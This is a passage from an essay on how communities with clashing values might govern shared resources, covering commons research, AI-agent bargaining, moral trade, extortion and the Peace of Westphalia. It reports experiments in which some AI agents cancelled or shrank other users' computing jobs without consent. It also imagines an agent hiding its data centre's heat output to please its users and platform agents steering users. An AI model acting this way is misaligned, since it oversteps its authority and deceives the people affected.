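A lawsuit may help less here than it did in Los Angeles. There the water users were parties to the case, so the court could bind them to a settlement. Nevada is suing the federal government, not the upper-basin states, and mainly argues that officials broke the rules on how agencies make decisions. If it wins, the government may have to write a new plan, but the states would still disagree about how to share the water.

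### Communities that want different things

Communities with different values may disagree about whether a practice should exist at all. The people in these shared-resource cases had more in common. The Colorado River states all want water, and the resource users Ostrom studied mostly agreed that their resource should last, though they argued about who could take how much.

Amy Poteete and Elinor Ostrom reviewed research on forest users in several countries in *Heterogeneity, Group Size and Collective Action* (2004). They found that differences within a group did not always prevent cooperation, and that good rules could reduce those differences or make up for them. For example, a group might ask richer members to contribute more. These findings are encouraging for communities that share a river but differ in wealth, language or religion. But the people in these studies were all trying to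 manage a forest they used, so we can learn little from them about groups that disagree over whether anyone should cut down trees.

The International Whaling Commission shows that agreeing on the science may not settle a dispute when members no longer share an aim. Whaling countries created it after the Second World War to keep enough whales alive to hunt. Later, many countries joined that had no whaling industry and thought killing whales was wrong. In 1982 the members voted to suspend commercial whaling. The commission's scientists worked out a cautious way to set quotas, and the commission accepted it in 1994 but never lifted the ban. Japan left in 2019 and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. Shared facts made a deal possible in the Raymond Basin because everyone there wanted a sustainable limit, whereas many members of the whaling commission wanted a limit of zero whatever the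 scientists found.

The design principles also depend on people knowing who belongs to the group. Ash and Birch could not apply the third, which gives most people affected by the rules a say in them, until they settled whether digital minds count as people.

Ash and Birch could still keep their dispute over digital minds separate from managing the river. A board that dealt only with water temperature could work even if its members despised one another. The Indus Waters Treaty of 1960 between India and Pakistan stayed in force through several wars. But other disputes can still spread to water. In April 2025, India blamed Pakistan after gunmen killed 26 people in Kashmir, and suspended its part in the treaty.

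Sara Singleton and Michael Taylor, cited by Cox and colleagues, argue that Ostrom's successful groups had something more basic in common, which is that their members were all vulnerable to one another. Upstream and downstream towns are not. Abundance could weaken cooperation further. Several studies in the review found that where people had closer links to outside markets, users cooperated less or resources were in worse condition, perhaps because people depended less on the shared resource. Someone in Ash with cheap desalinated water may not care what happens to the river. But Birch would also lose less if the river board failed.

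### Who holds the power

The bodies in a polycentric system are rarely equal partners, though polycentric theory has often treated them as roughly equal. Cox and colleagues describe critics who accept that users should help make the rules but worry that powerful local people or outside officials may take control of the process. The household wells of the Central Valley are an example of this problem.

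In *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (2019), Morrison and colleagues distinguish three kinds of power: the power that formal rules grant, the power to decide how strictly to apply those rules when carrying them out, and the power to define the problem. For example, if Ash persuades the river board that its data centres are a matter of water temperature, the board will never discuss the minds inside them.

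Powerful groups can also capture a single central authority, so this criticism doesn't show that one would be fairer. Having many bodies gives a weaker group more places to complain, and one of them may listen. But a rich community can afford to send skilled representatives to all of them, while a poor community may struggle to staff even one. AI agents could reduce that disadvantage by reading documents and drafting arguments, but they could also let rich communities flood every board with proposals.

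### Polycentric rules for AI systems

Some AI researchers want to govern AI systems in a similar way. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that ways of resolving conflict, rather than shared goals, hold a society together. People learn what is appropriate in each setting partly from other people's approval and disapproval. An AI system should therefore follow the standards of the community it is working in, so a comedy writer's assistant would behave differently from a teacher's. One of the paper's proposals is to let many groups, rather than a single developer, carry out the later stages of a model's training.

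In *Positive Alignment* (2026), Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, who include researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, want AI to help people flourish as well as avoid harming them. They recognise that such AI could become paternalistic if its developer decided what a good life is, so they want users and communities to decide for themselves. They call for many legitimate centres of oversight and list institutions that could provide this oversight, including public constitutions, audits, dispute resolution and standards that let different systems work together.

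These proposals cover some of Ostrom's principles much better than others.

| Design principle | What the AI proposals offer | What a working system would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Communities shape the AI they use | A rule for an AI that serves two communities at once |
| Local fit and proportionality | Behaviour suited to each setting | A fair way to share the costs of oversight and harm |
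| A say in the rules | Users and communities choose the AI's aims | A voice for outsiders whom the AI affects |
| Accountable monitors | Audits | Auditors who answer to the affected communities |
| Graduated penalties | AI that responds to approval and disapproval | Rising penalties for developers and communities that break the rules |
| Cheap dispute settlement | Both treat conflict resolution as essential | A forum that both sides of a dispute accept |
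| Outside recognition | Respect for each community's choices | Protection from a developer or government that overrides them |
| Nesting | Many centres of oversight and common standards | An agreed limit on when a larger body may overrule a smaller one |

The proposals are strongest on local fit and on letting people help make the rules, and weakest on penalties and nesting, which matter most when one community's AI harms another. An AI that learns from its own users' approval will become good at pleasing them, so if Ash's users approve of an agent that hides how much heat its data centre puts into the river, their approval will make the problem worse. The agent would also need to respond to Birch's disapproval, and someone would have to decide how much weight to give it.

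Nobody has tested either proposal between real communities, so the case for them rests on argument and on the analogy with forests and water. The analogy is weak on outside recognition. A village can usually keep using its forest while it argues with a ministry about its rights. A community that relies on a company's AI can shape it only as far as the company allows, and the company can change or withdraw it overnight. A community could avoid this by running its own copy of an open model, but it could then remove safeguards that its neighbours were counting on, and a polycentric system would need a way to prevent that.

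## Bargaining over spillovers, with AI agents as negotiators

Ash and Birch could settle some disputes by paying each other, without a joint board or a common court. Goldstein and Salib rely on Ronald Coase, who explained in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) why such deals can work even when neither side accepts that it is in the wrong.

Suppose a practice is worth $10 million a year to Ash and costs Birch $14 million. The starting entitlement is the right a party has before bargaining begins. If Ash holds it, Ash may continue the practice until Birch pays it to stop, and a payment of $12 million would leave each $2 million better off. If Birch holds it, Ash needs permission and would have to offer at least $14 million, more than the practice is worth to Ash. The practice stops in both cases, but Birch pays $12 million in the first and nothing in the second. If the practice cost Birch only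 $6 million, it would continue in both cases.

Economists call this the Coase theorem. When rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing, the parties reach the arrangement with the highest total value, whoever starts with the right. Coase was more interested in what happens when bargaining is costly. The deal between Ash and Birch creates $4 million of value, so if negotiating and enforcing it cost $5 million, Ash would continue the practice. If Birch held the right instead, the practice would stop without a deal.

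### Personal agents that make deals

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier (2025) argues that AI could remove most of these costs. He works on AI policy at Google DeepMind and wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He proposes giving everyone an AI agent that learns their preferences and negotiates for them in the background. If your child has asthma, your agent quotes diesel lorries a high price for using your street, and a delivery company's agent either pays or picks another route. If a neighbour in labour needs to reach hospital quickly, the agents drop the charge.

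Goldstein and Salib also expect AI to lower transaction costs, but Krier says more about people who refuse to cooperate. Suppose a developer needs the consent of ten homeowners. Each can demand most of the developer's profit, because any one of them can block the project. Krier suggests they form a bargaining club. Each homeowner privately tells a software program the least they would accept, and the program makes the developer a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Because everyone receives the same price, Krier thinks a homeowner who exaggerated would get no extra money and might prevent the deal.

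This works less well when people's figures differ. If nine homeowners would accept $10,000 each and the tenth wants $50,000, a common price must be at least $50,000 each to satisfy everyone, or $500,000 in all. A developer willing to pay $300,000 would refuse, although the ten would have accepted $140,000 between them. The tenth homeowner can also gain by exaggerating, because their figure sets the price. If the software instead paid each person their own figure, all ten could gain by exaggerating.

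Krier proposes a fee for people who keep naming absurd prices. It would work like a Harberger tax, which charges owners a percentage of the value they claim for their property. At 1%, someone who demanded $10 million to accept a building would owe $100,000 a year. This would discourage bluffing, but sincere objectors, such as Birch's residents, would owe just as much.

Bargaining also favours people with more money. Krier would give poor people vouchers for agents, or give everyone a basic allowance of computing power. He would have people decide some questions, such as the character of a neighbourhood, by equal votes instead of payments. Vouchers would give a poor community a skilled negotiator, but not much more to offer in a bargain. Equal votes work less well between communities, because the larger one would always win.

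In *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025), the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues also expect agents to make bargaining much easier, but they leave open whether people will be better off. Agents can run many negotiations at once and wait longer than a person would. They could also make it practical to match people with jobs or homes using full rankings of thousands of options, which few people have time to write.

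However, some of the effort that agents save is useful because it discourages unimportant requests. If AI makes tailored job applications almost effortless, employers may receive so many that they struggle to find the right candidate. Similarly, a million agents in Birch could demand compensation for every smell and sound from Ash, and Ash would have trouble telling which claims mattered. A small charge for each claim would help, much as Shahidi and colleagues think social media sites may charge for each post.

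The two works also differ on whether rich people will have better agents. Krier expects good agents to become so cheap that everyone has one, just as a billionaire's phone is no better than yours. Shahidi and colleagues think this depends on whether an agent performs better with more computing power. If it does, people may spend more on their agents when more is at stake, until the extra power stops helping. They also warn that an agent supplied by a platform may steer its user towards whatever suits the platform. Ash's government might likewise steer its residents if it supplied their agents.

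### What each side keeps to itself

Even free and instant negotiation can fail, because each side gains by hiding how much it wants a deal. Ash can exaggerate what the practice is worth, and Birch can play down how much it suffers. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proved that no bargaining procedure fully overcomes this problem.

Their theorem covers a buyer and a seller who each know only their own value for something. If the ranges of possible values overlap, no procedure can meet all four of these conditions:

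- Both sides take part voluntarily.
- Neither side expects to gain by misreporting its value.
- No outsider adds money.
- They trade whenever the buyer's value is higher than the seller's.

The second condition is less restrictive than it looks. If people misreport their figures under some procedure, software could ask for their honest figures and make the same changes for them, with the same results.

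In the standard example, the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If they traded whenever the buyer's value was higher, the average gain from trade would be 1/6. A buyer with value *v* would then trade with probability *v*, the chance that the seller's value is lower. To keep him from understating his value, his expected gain has to rise at the rate *v* as his value rises, so it must be at least *v*²/2. The average of *v*²/2 is 1/6, and the same reasoning gives the seller 1/6 too. A textbook chapter, *18.2 Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem*, points out that keeping both sides honest therefore requires giving them twice as much as the trade creates.

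The best procedure without a subsidy has to give up some worthwhile deals. In this example, the two sides trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The average gain is 9/64, about 84% of the possible 1/6. The procedure rules out 44% of the deals that would have helped both sides, although these are the deals with the smallest gains.

A simple game does as well as any procedure can here. Each side names a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Suppose Ash and Birch use it to bargain over the practice that is worth $10 million to Ash and costs Birch $14 million, and each knows only that the other's figure is between 0 and $20 million. In the equilibrium that Myerson and Satterthwaite describe, Ash asks for two-thirds of its value plus $5 million, or about $11.7 million. Birch offers two-thirds of its loss plus about $1.7 million, or $11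 million. Birch's offer is below Ash's price, so the practice continues even though both could have gained from a deal to end it.

Smarter agents can't escape this result by negotiating better, but they could make the information less private. An AI inspector that both sides trusted could estimate Ash's profits from its accounts and Birch's losses from its fish catch. It would have much more trouble measuring how strongly Birch's residents feel about digital minds.

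Bundling disputes could also help. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa, 2026) gives international agreements as an example of negotiations over several linked policies. *Overcoming Incentive Constraints by Linking Decisions* (Jackson and Sonnenschein, 2007) shows that combining many similar but independent decisions reduces the incentive to lie. If Birch may call only a tenth of its complaints serious, it can't exaggerate one without playing down another. This method would suit agents that handle thousands of small disputes, but it doesn't help with a single large one.

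The theorem does not apply if both sides already know that Birch loses more than Ash gains, because they can then agree on a price in between. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that fully efficient deals are also possible if the parties dislike risk enough, or if their wealth strongly affects what they will pay. The losses shrink as the number of buyers and sellers grows, but a spillover between two neighbours has only one of each.

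### Deals that need many people

If each of Birch's residents had a right to be free of the practice, Ash would need all of them to agree. Even if each resident had a 99.9% chance of accepting, the chance that a thousand residents all accepted would be only 37%. If Ash had the right to continue the practice, Birch's residents would have to collect the money to pay Ash, and each would hope to free-ride on the others' contributions.

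Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) considers whether voluntary contracts could prevent free-riding once superintelligent AI has removed many of the usual obstacles to deals. In an assurance contract, people promise to pay only if enough others do. If everyone has to sign, one stubborn or mistaken person can block the contract, but if 90% is enough, each person can hope to be in the 10% who don't pay. Promising signers a small reward if the contract fails barely helps, because free-riders are counting on the contract to succeed.

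Forethought also considers people who could use advanced technology to change what they care about. Suppose a contract collects money only from those who care about a cause. Someone could make himself stop caring, knowing that the others would still fund it. If everyone did this, nobody would pay. Forethought hasn't ruled out a voluntary solution, but for now it prefers governments that can tax.

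Birch's government could tax its residents and bargain with Ash on their behalf, which would reduce the negotiation from thousands of parties to two. But the residents would have to trust their government to represent them, and some would pay to stop a practice they didn't mind.

### Who has to pay whom

Coase's example assumes that the law has already assigned the right, but Ash and Birch may disagree about who holds it. Their dispute could cost more than the deal is worth. Stopping the practice creates $4 million of value, but if the price of stopping is $12 million, holding the right is worth $12 million to each side. Each could spend almost that much on lawyers, propaganda or soldiers before they started to negotiate.

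Krier accepts that agents cannot settle who starts with which right. He would start with the rights that centuries of court decisions have established, and let democratic politics change them. This is a sensible answer for noise or traffic in London, where everyone is subject to the same courts and legislature. Ash and Birch have separate courts and legislatures, and each court system would probably uphold its own community's claim.

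Who holds the right can also affect whether the practice continues. Suppose the practice is worth $10 million to Ash, and Birch is poor and could pay at most $8 million to stop it, but would demand $14 million to allow it. The practice would continue if Ash held the right, because Birch couldn't pay enough to stop it, and would end if Birch held the right, because Ash wouldn't pay $14 million. Krier acknowledges this effect of wealth. He adds that people often demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and leaves open whether an agent should correct this habit or respect it.

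The right could instead belong to the digital minds, so that Ash would have to buy their labour. That would give the minds something to bargain with, but if Ash had designed them to want only to work, they might work for free.

### Trading one conviction for another

Some people refuse to name a price. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues asked Israeli settlers and Palestinians about hypothetical peace deals that required giving up something many of them held sacred, such as land or the right of refugees to return. Adding money made the people who held it sacred more hostile to the deal. They were less hostile when the other side also gave up something it held sacred. An AI agent that answered every moral objection with a cash offer could therefore make a conflict worse.

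*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) defines moral trade as trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views. The parties need not pay each other. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who worries about the suffering of farm animals, and Paul eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight global poverty. Paul agrees to become a vegetarian if Victoria gives 1% of her income to the poor. Both think the world is better for the deal, though neither has changed their moral views.

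People with opposite views on an issue can trade too. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a group that supports gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one that supports gun control. Their donations would largely cancel out. If they both like Oxfam, they can give it the $2,000 instead. Similarly, Ash might let its digital minds rest one day in seven if Birch spent more on medical research, which Ash thinks Birch shamefully neglects. Gibbard's way out of Sen's paradox relies on a deal of this kind.

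Such trades need two kinds of trust, which Ord calls factual and counterfactual. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't eating meat in secret, and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. AI monitors could help with factual trust, and each side could put down a deposit that it would lose if it cheated. Counterfactual trust is harder to establish because nobody can inspect what would have happened without the deal. Ord expects this to be less of a problem in short agreements between people who know each other well.

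There are few real examples of such bargains outside politics. During the 2000 US presidential election, websites helped supporters of Al Gore and Ralph Nader in different states swap votes. A federal appeals court later ruled that honest swaps without payment were protected speech. In 2012 another site planned to match donations to the Republicans and Democrats and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any matches, apparently because of unresolved legal questions.

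The gains could be much larger in future. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* suggests that a minority who care about digital minds could pay an indifferent majority to treat them better, if better treatment were cheap. It also predicts that superintelligence will make contracts much easier to enforce. But there is less to gain when two groups care about the same thing and want opposite uses for it. For example, two people who worship different gods may find it harder to strike a deal with each other than either would with an environmentalist. Ash and Birch may have this difficulty, because Birch wants to free the same minds that Ash wants to use.

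### Being paid to stop

A community might start a practice only because its neighbour would pay to end it. Suppose a community called Ash gains nothing from keeping digital minds in distress, but its neighbour Birch would pay up to $14 million to stop it. If Ash has the right to continue, the two can agree on a payment and the harmful practice ends, as Coase described. But Birch is poorer than if Ash had never started, and Ash now has an incentive to start other practices that Birch would pay to end.

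Something similar happened in carbon markets. Under the Kyoto Protocol, factories could earn credits by destroying waste gases that warm the climate. Lambert Schneider and Anja Kollmuss's *Perverse Effects of Carbon Markets on HFC-23 and SF6 Abatement Projects in Russia* (2015) found that Russian plants produced far more waste gas once they could earn credits for destroying it.

Ord recognises this danger. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that a vegetarian would pay him to stop. Ord doubts that this would make moral trade harmful overall, because people would stop making offers if they thought this made things worse. His reply is convincing for small voluntary deals, but less so if Ash is holding a million minds in distress, since Birch could discourage the next threat only by abandoning them.

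In *Convergence and Compromise*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, writing for Forethought, distinguish such threats from ordinary trade. Both sides of a trade can agree that it made the world no worse, but the victim of a threat may think it made the world worse whether or not they gave in. Threats work best against people who care deeply about something the threatener doesn't value, so the differences in values that make moral trade possible also make extortion possible.

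Carrying out even a few threats could cancel the gains from trade. Suppose 99% of a future society's resources go to things that Birch values at 1 per unit, and 1% go to carrying out threats, which Birch values at −100 per unit. For every 100 units, Birch counts 99 of good and 100 of bad, so it would have preferred that none of it existed. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that many moral views give bad things extra weight. Conscientious people could also lose most of their resources without anyone carrying out a threat, because they would give in and be less willing to threaten others in return.

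Birch could defend itself by committing never to pay Ash to stop a practice it started in order to be paid. If Ash believed this, it would have nothing to gain from starting one. But Birch would need to know why Ash had started, which is another problem of counterfactual trust. And if Ash had already committed to carrying out its threat, neither side could back down, and the minds would suffer. The two could instead agree that Birch would pay only to end practices that existed before a certain date. That would discourage new threats, but it would reward Ash for its existing practices.

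Tobias Baumann proposed a stranger defence in *Using Surrogate Goals to Deflect Threats* (2018). Birch would build its negotiating agent to object to some harmless event, such as someone making a particular metal sphere, as strongly as it objects to suffering. An extortionist could then threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to cause suffering, and nobody would suffer if he carried out the threat. For this to work, the extortionist would have to believe that the agent really cared about the sphere, and Birch would still lose anything the agent paid him.

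A common authority could ban extortion, though MacAskill and Moorhouse aren't sure that groups with different values would all accept such a ban or that it would last. They also note that there is little public research on threats, partly because writing about threats might encourage people to make them.

### Causes that everyone supports a little

Communities may also fail to pay for things that nearly all of them want. Forethought uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty in distant countries. It is like a moral spillover in reverse, because people gain from knowing about it. People who don't pay still benefit, so everyone has a reason to free-ride.

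Forethought illustrates the problem with 10 billion people and $100 trillion. Each person's welfare is

√*x* + 0.025*y* + (5 × 10<sup>−12</sup>)*g*

*x* is what a person spends on basic needs and comforts, *y* is what they spend on projects that only they value, such as simulated copies of themselves, and *g* is what everyone together spends on a shared good. Each person spends $400 on basics, the point at which another dollar would add only 0.025 to their welfare. They spend the rest on their own projects, because a dollar for the shared good adds almost nothing to their own welfare.

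If they all agree to contribute, each person's dollar brings 10 billion dollars to the shared good. That adds 0.05 to the person's welfare, twice as much as spending the dollar on a private project would.

| Who decides | Basics | Private projects | Shared good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person owns everything | $400 | Nearly $100 trillion | 0 |
| 10 billion people decide separately | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | 0 |
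| 10 billion people decide together | $1 trillion | 0 | $99 trillion |

This counts against dividing the world into many small communities, even if each can tax its own members. Suppose a million people each gain a thousandth of a cent from every dollar spent on a shared cause, so the dollar is worth $10 to them in total. If they form five communities of 200,000, each community will fund the cause, because every dollar it spends is worth $2 to its own members. If they form a thousand communities of 1,000, none will fund it, because a dollar is worth only one cent to each community's members, and everyone will be worse off. Forethought therefore wants power to be widely shared, but opposes a world of millions of independent communities that nobody can require to contribute.

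The argument is strong if people's moral concerns resemble those in the model, but they may not. Many people today seem to give a roughly fixed share of their money to good causes, however much good each dollar does, so a joint fund would not persuade them to give more. For some other preferences, Forethought finds that spreading wealth more widely can reduce spending on shared goods even when people coordinate. A popular cause can also be bad, such as punishing wrongdoers too harshly, and people who object would have to pay for it too. Still, anyone who wants to divide the world into many small communities needs some way to fund the things they all care about.

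### How AI agents share resources

Experiments have begun to test what happens when each person has their own agent. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, gave AI agents 77 tasks in which several users needed the same limited resource. In some runs, one agent served everyone. In others, each user had a separate agent, and the agents could send one another messages. The researchers tested up to five models in each setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had these results in three of them:

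| Shared resource | Measure of success | One agent per user | One agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Share of the best possible value | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for adding code to a project | Share of the best possible value | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a special request. A single agent honoured the request about twice as often as a team of agents did. The team's agents usually sent a message about the request, but the booking agent often made the booking before reading it.

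The agents often did too little rather than fight. When the groups sharing a computing budget grew from four users to sixteen, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that took any action fell from 66% to 10%. Agents from OpenAI and the Qwen family were more aggressive, cancelling or shrinking other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did this. Runs with this interference usually produced more total value than other runs of the same task, but a community that cares about its rights might still prefer a less productive agent that doesn't interfere.

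Simple changes removed much of the gap. In the clinic, clearer instructions about booking urgent patients and acting on information from other callers raised the Opus 5 teams' success from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the single agent's. With the computing budget, teams of four or eight beat the single agent once they had a lead agent told to rank jobs by value. Paliskara and colleagues warn that a lead may not be available when people's agents meet in the outside world.

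Agents can also interfere with one another because they think alike. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents saw the same record and chose where to send their requests. Giving every agent in a group a different number raised the average from 6.0 to 7.25 completed jobs out of eight for OpenAI's Sol, and from 5.0 to 7.25 for Google's Gemini. Giving them all the same number helped Gemini much less and made Sol's results worse. Anthropic's Haiku made the same choice every time, whatever it saw. Communities that buy their agents from the same few companies could have this problem on a much larger scale.

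Studies of buying and selling have found other weaknesses. In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), Shenzhe Zhu and colleagues had AI agents haggle over consumer goods. Some models got much better deals for their users than others, and some agents overspent or accepted unreasonable prices. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that agents strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave fast sellers a large advantage over good ones. Both studies used models that are now out of date, and newer ones may make fewer such mistakes. But even if two communities' agents both improve, one could still be weaker than the other, and the community it represents might not notice that it was getting worse deals.

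The agents in *Worse Together* didn't buy or sell rights, and their users had competing needs rather than opposed moral views. The lead agent succeeded because the researchers had already decided what each job was worth and told it to put the most valuable jobs first. Ash and Birch would be a harder test, because they would have to agree on how much a digital mind's rest is worth before they could give a lead agent the same instruction.

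## Common rules and who enforces them

Ash and Birch will bargain only while neither can take what it wants by force. Bargaining therefore depends on common rules, the minimum that every community must obey, and usually on an enforcer that applies them to all. Most people who want a world of many communities would keep these rules few, because each one excludes some way of life.

### What the rules might contain

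The least restrictive common rule is a ban on attacking other communities. It forbids conquest but still allows Nozick's missionaries to try to persuade their neighbours. Violations are easy to recognise when soldiers cross a border, but the victim of a cyberattack may not know who was behind it.

A right to leave goes further. People can use it only if they know about other places, can get to them and can find one that will take them. Scott Alexander therefore gives UniGov, the central government of his archipelago, embassies that hand out free tickets and a capital that admits anyone. Almost any community could accept a right that meant only having no guards at the border, but a community that relied on keeping its members ignorant of the outside world could not survive Alexander's version.

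Children need even more protection, because they may be too young to know that they can leave, or may feel that leaving would betray their families. Alexander would protect them with strict laws on how parents raise children and with the class about other communities that every child must take. The class is supposed to give children a "non-brainwashed view of the world", and UniGov would have to decide what counts as one.

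| Common rule | Ways of life it would end or change | What the enforcer has to watch |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | Conquest | Borders, armies and computer networks |
| A real right to leave | Lifelong servitude and enforced ignorance of other places | Whether people who stay are free to go |
| Protection of children | Upbringings that leave children unable to live anywhere else | Homes and schools |
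| Limits on catastrophic weapons | Secret research, and refusal to admit foreign inspectors | Laboratories and large data centres |
| Standards for digital minds | Ash's main industry | What every large computer is running |

Ash could accept the first four rules if the right to leave covered only humans. Birch would then help pay for an enforcer that protected Ash from anyone who tried to free its minds. If the right also covered digital minds, it would end Ash's way of life even without the fifth rule.

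The penalties also need to be credible. In Alexander's story, UniGov burns the city of any community that coerces someone into staying. That would harm the people UniGov was trying to free, so a community might doubt that it would carry out the threat. Penalties that start small, as in Ostrom's successful groups, would be more credible.

### The Peace of Augsburg

The Holy Roman Empire tried a version of such rules for two and a half centuries. It was a loose union of several hundred mostly German territories under an elected emperor. The Reformation divided its rulers between Catholics and Lutherans, and after two wars they agreed on a religious peace at Augsburg in 1555.

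*The Religious Peace of Augsburg (September 25, 1555)*, reproduced in German History in Documents and Images, barred rulers from attacking one another over religion or cutting off one another's food and trade. Each ruler could set the religion of his own territory. Subjects who disagreed could sell their property and leave with their families, after paying any overdue taxes and a fee for release from servile obligations. In 1586 a law professor, Joachim Stephan, summed up the arrangement as *cuius regio, eius religio*, which *Augsburg, Religious Peace of (1555)* translates as "whose the regime, his the religion".

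This gave people a right to leave, but only rulers could choose how a community lived. If a prince converted, he could order everyone in his territory to convert or leave, so those who kept their beliefs were the ones who had to move.

The peace also protected only Catholics and Lutherans. In the 1560s the Elector Palatine, one of the seven princes who chose the emperor, adopted Calvinism, a third form of Christianity.

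The worst gap concerned church lands. Catholic bishops and abbots ruled their own territories, and a bishop who became Lutheran might take his territory with him. The two sides could not agree, so King Ferdinand, acting for his brother the emperor, imposed a rule that such a bishop had to resign and a Catholic had to replace him. Many Lutherans never accepted it. When the Archbishop of Cologne became a Protestant in 1582 and tried to keep his lands, Bavarian and Spanish troops drove him out. He was also one of the seven electors who chose the emperor, and his conversion would have given Protestants a four-to-three majority.

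### How the courts stopped working

Disputes over church property were supposed to go to the Imperial Chamber Court. The Empire's rulers took turns sitting on a commission that reviewed the court's contested judgments. In 1588 it was Magdeburg's turn. The archbishopric had a Protestant administrator whom Catholics refused to recognise, and the emperor suspended the commission rather than seat him. Another body took over the reviews, but its Protestant members walked out in 1601 over four cases about monasteries. The court could still hear cases, but a losing party that asked for a review might never get one.

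More disputes then went to the Imperial Aulic Council, whose judges the emperor chose. Protestants did not trust the council, and events in Donauwörth seemed to prove them right. Donauwörth was a self-governing city with a Protestant majority and a small Catholic minority, and the peace of 1555 protected both religions in such cities. In 1606 Protestants attacked a Catholic procession there. The council warned the city, and after more unrest the emperor outlawed the city.

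The emperor had a fair case, since the city's Catholics had a right to worship. The Protestant Duke of Württemberg, who led the region's forces, should have carried out the sentence, but the emperor gave the job to Maximilian, the Catholic Duke of Bavaria. Maximilian occupied the city in December 1607, kept it as security for his costs and restored Catholicism. To Protestants, it looked as if the emperor had used a genuine offence to help his Catholic allies take a city.

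A few weeks later the Imperial Diet, the assembly of the Empire's rulers, met in Regensburg. Protestants asked it to confirm the peace of 1555, but Catholics wanted them to return the church lands they had taken since the 1550s. The Diet broke up without a decision. The Elector Palatine formed a Protestant Union in 1608, and Maximilian founded a Catholic League the next year.

Historians disagree about how far these failures caused the Thirty Years' War, which began with a revolt in Bohemia in 1618. Wilson reviews the debate in *The Thirty Years War 1618-48*. Axel Gotthard argues that the peace of 1555 hid the disagreement behind deliberately vague wording, and that by 1608 the two camps could no longer communicate. Johannes Burkhardt thinks the war was avoidable, and says historians who describe the Bohemian revolt as a spark in a powder barrel should check whether the powder was dry. The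 leaders of the Union and the League met in February 1618, apparently in a serious attempt to reduce tension. Most of the Union's weaker members had joined it as a kind of insurance.

Wilson (2008), in *The causes of the Thirty Years War 1618-48*, also rejects the idea that irreconcilable religious hatred made war inevitable. He blames the war on tension in the Empire and a simultaneous crisis in the emperor's family, which together undermined confidence that the emperor could solve the Empire's constitutional problems. Gotthard and Wilson disagree about the role of religion, but in both accounts the Empire lacked a referee whom both sides trusted when it needed one.

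### What changed in 1648

The Peace of Westphalia ended the war, which had killed perhaps a fifth or more of the Empire's people. One of its treaties, the Treaty of Osnabrück, kept the Peace of Augsburg but fixed several of its faults. German History in Documents and Images reproduces much of the treaty.

The first repair was a fixed reference date. Whichever side had held a piece of church land on 1 January 1624 would keep it. Protestants had wanted 1618, before their defeats, and Catholics had wanted 1630, after the emperor's victories. Judges now had to decide only who had held the land on that day, instead of who had the better claim under the rules of 1555.

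Where people could worship also depended on the practice in 1624. Lutherans who had practised their religion under a Catholic ruler at any time that year could continue. Other Lutherans and Catholics whose faith differed from their ruler's could pray at home, attend services in a neighbouring territory and send their children to foreign schools of their own faith. Guilds, hospitals and cemeteries could not turn them away. A ruler who converted could no longer make his subjects convert.

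The second repair concerned voting. Catholics had a majority in the Diet, so they could win any vote on religion. From 1648, if the Diet divided along religious lines, Catholics and Protestants discussed the matter separately and had to reach an agreement, so neither could outvote the other. The Imperial Chamber Court got 26 Catholic and 24 Protestant judges, and four cities with mixed populations divided their public offices equally between the two faiths.

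The settlement was still narrow. It gave Calvinists the same protection as Catholics and Lutherans but barred every other religion. The emperor's family could keep enforcing Catholicism in most of its own lands. Schmidt points out in *The Peace of Westphalia as fundamental law of the complementary Empire-State* that rulers could still expel religious dissenters if they gave three years' notice.

Schmidt thinks the new rules soon made conflict less likely, because subjects and rulers knew their legal position and could go to court. Requiring the two sides to agree could have deadlocked the Diet, and Frederick the Great of Prussia tried to exploit the rule during the Seven Years' War. But the two sides rarely used the formal procedure, and usually settled beforehand or dropped the matter. *An Empire for Our Times*, a discussion of Wilson's work, likewise reports that German princes after 1648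 preferred going to court over fighting one another.

This is good evidence that people with incompatible beliefs can live under a common law for a long time, but weaker evidence that these particular clauses were responsible, because rulers who had lived through a generation of war also had reason to avoid another. The rules did not always hold. In 1731 the Archbishop of Salzburg expelled about 20,000 Protestants and gave those without property eight days to leave instead of three years. Protestant rulers protested but did not go to war, and Prussia took in most of the refugees.

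Ash and Birch could use a reference date to set limits on the heat they release into the river. Each might keep the right to release as much as it did last year, and pay to release more. The same method would be much harsher for digital minds, because Ash would keep every mind it owned on the chosen day. Requiring both to agree would also favour Ash, since nothing would change until Ash consented. In 1648, by contrast, both blocs wanted protection from each other, so a mutual veto was useful to both.

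### The enforcer's dilemma

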